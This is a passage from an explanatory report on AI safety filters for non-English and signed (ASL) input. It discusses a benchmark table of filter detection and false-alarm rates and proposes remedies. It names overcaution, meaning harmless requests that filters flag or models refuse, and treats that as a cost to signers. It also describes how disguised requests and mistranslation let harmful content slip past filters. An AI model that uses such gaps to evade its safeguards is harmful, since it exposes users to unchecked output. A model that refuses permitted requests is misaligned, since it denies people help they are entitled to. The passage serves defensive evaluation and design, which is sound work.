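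F1 combines missed violations and false alarms, so it doesn't measure how often a filter blocks harmless content. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the two errors separately for 13 language settings, all of them well resourced. Some of its harmful requests were plain and others sounded like professional enquiries. The table shows the percentage of each type that a filter flagged.

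| Filter | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Disguised, harmful | Harmless with risky terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 94 | 27 | 72 | 0 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67 | 22 | 21 | 2 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 44 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 46 | 46 | 47 | 45 |
| BabelGuard-7B | 99 | 6 | 97 | 19 |

Llama Guard 3 1B was no better than chance. BabelGuard-7B did best, but Zhao and colleagues built it themselves and trained it on data produced by the same process as the test data. BabelGuard-7B and gpt-oss-safeguard also received the relevant rule with each request, an advantage the other filters didn't have.

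Filters did worse on answers than on plain requests. BabelGuard-7B caught 49% of the unsafe answers and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 44%. The answers were deliberately borderline, so the filters should catch a larger share of obviously unsafe ones. The low rates still matter for the direct route, where the answer may be the only text a filter can check.

Developers are finding easier ways to extend safety filters to more languages. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages by similarity and trains a filter on only 13 of them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) translates harmful requests and similarly worded harmless ones into 46 languages, which should make a filter less likely to flag a request for its wording alone. Neither would cover ASL, because both need text. Filters such as *SingGuard* (2026) also accept images, but developers would first have to train them to interpret signing.

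### Matching the remedy to the route

On the translation route, the most useful improvement would be a translator that keeps negation, questions and fingerspelled names. The chatbot already receives English, so training it to refuse more wouldn't correct a mistranslation and could make it refuse more harmless requests. An English text filter can check the translation, but it will miss any harmful content the translator drops.

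Narrowing the gap directly would take training as well as filters. A developer could first use captioned videos to bring the model's activations for signing closer to those for English, then train it on a few thousand harmful signed requests, each paired with a similar harmless one. If recording those requests is too expensive, SEA is worth trying, but it needs testing on real signing first.

A separate translator could also run alongside the model and pass its English output to a text filter. Suppose the model refuses 70% of harmful signed requests and the translator and filter together catch 80%. If the two safeguards failed independently, only 6% of these requests would get past both (0.30 × 0.20). In practice the share would probably be higher, because both would tend to miss certain requests, such as those that depend on a fingerspelled name.

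The filter's false alarms also add to the model's. If the model wrongly refused 5% of risky-sounding harmless requests and the filter flagged 27%, as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b did with plain requests in *BabelSafe*, about 31% would be refused or flagged (1 − 0.95 × 0.73). When the filter flags a request, the system could show the signer its translation and ask whether it is right, instead of always blocking the request. That wouldn't stop someone who lies, but it would let a signer correct a mistranslated question.
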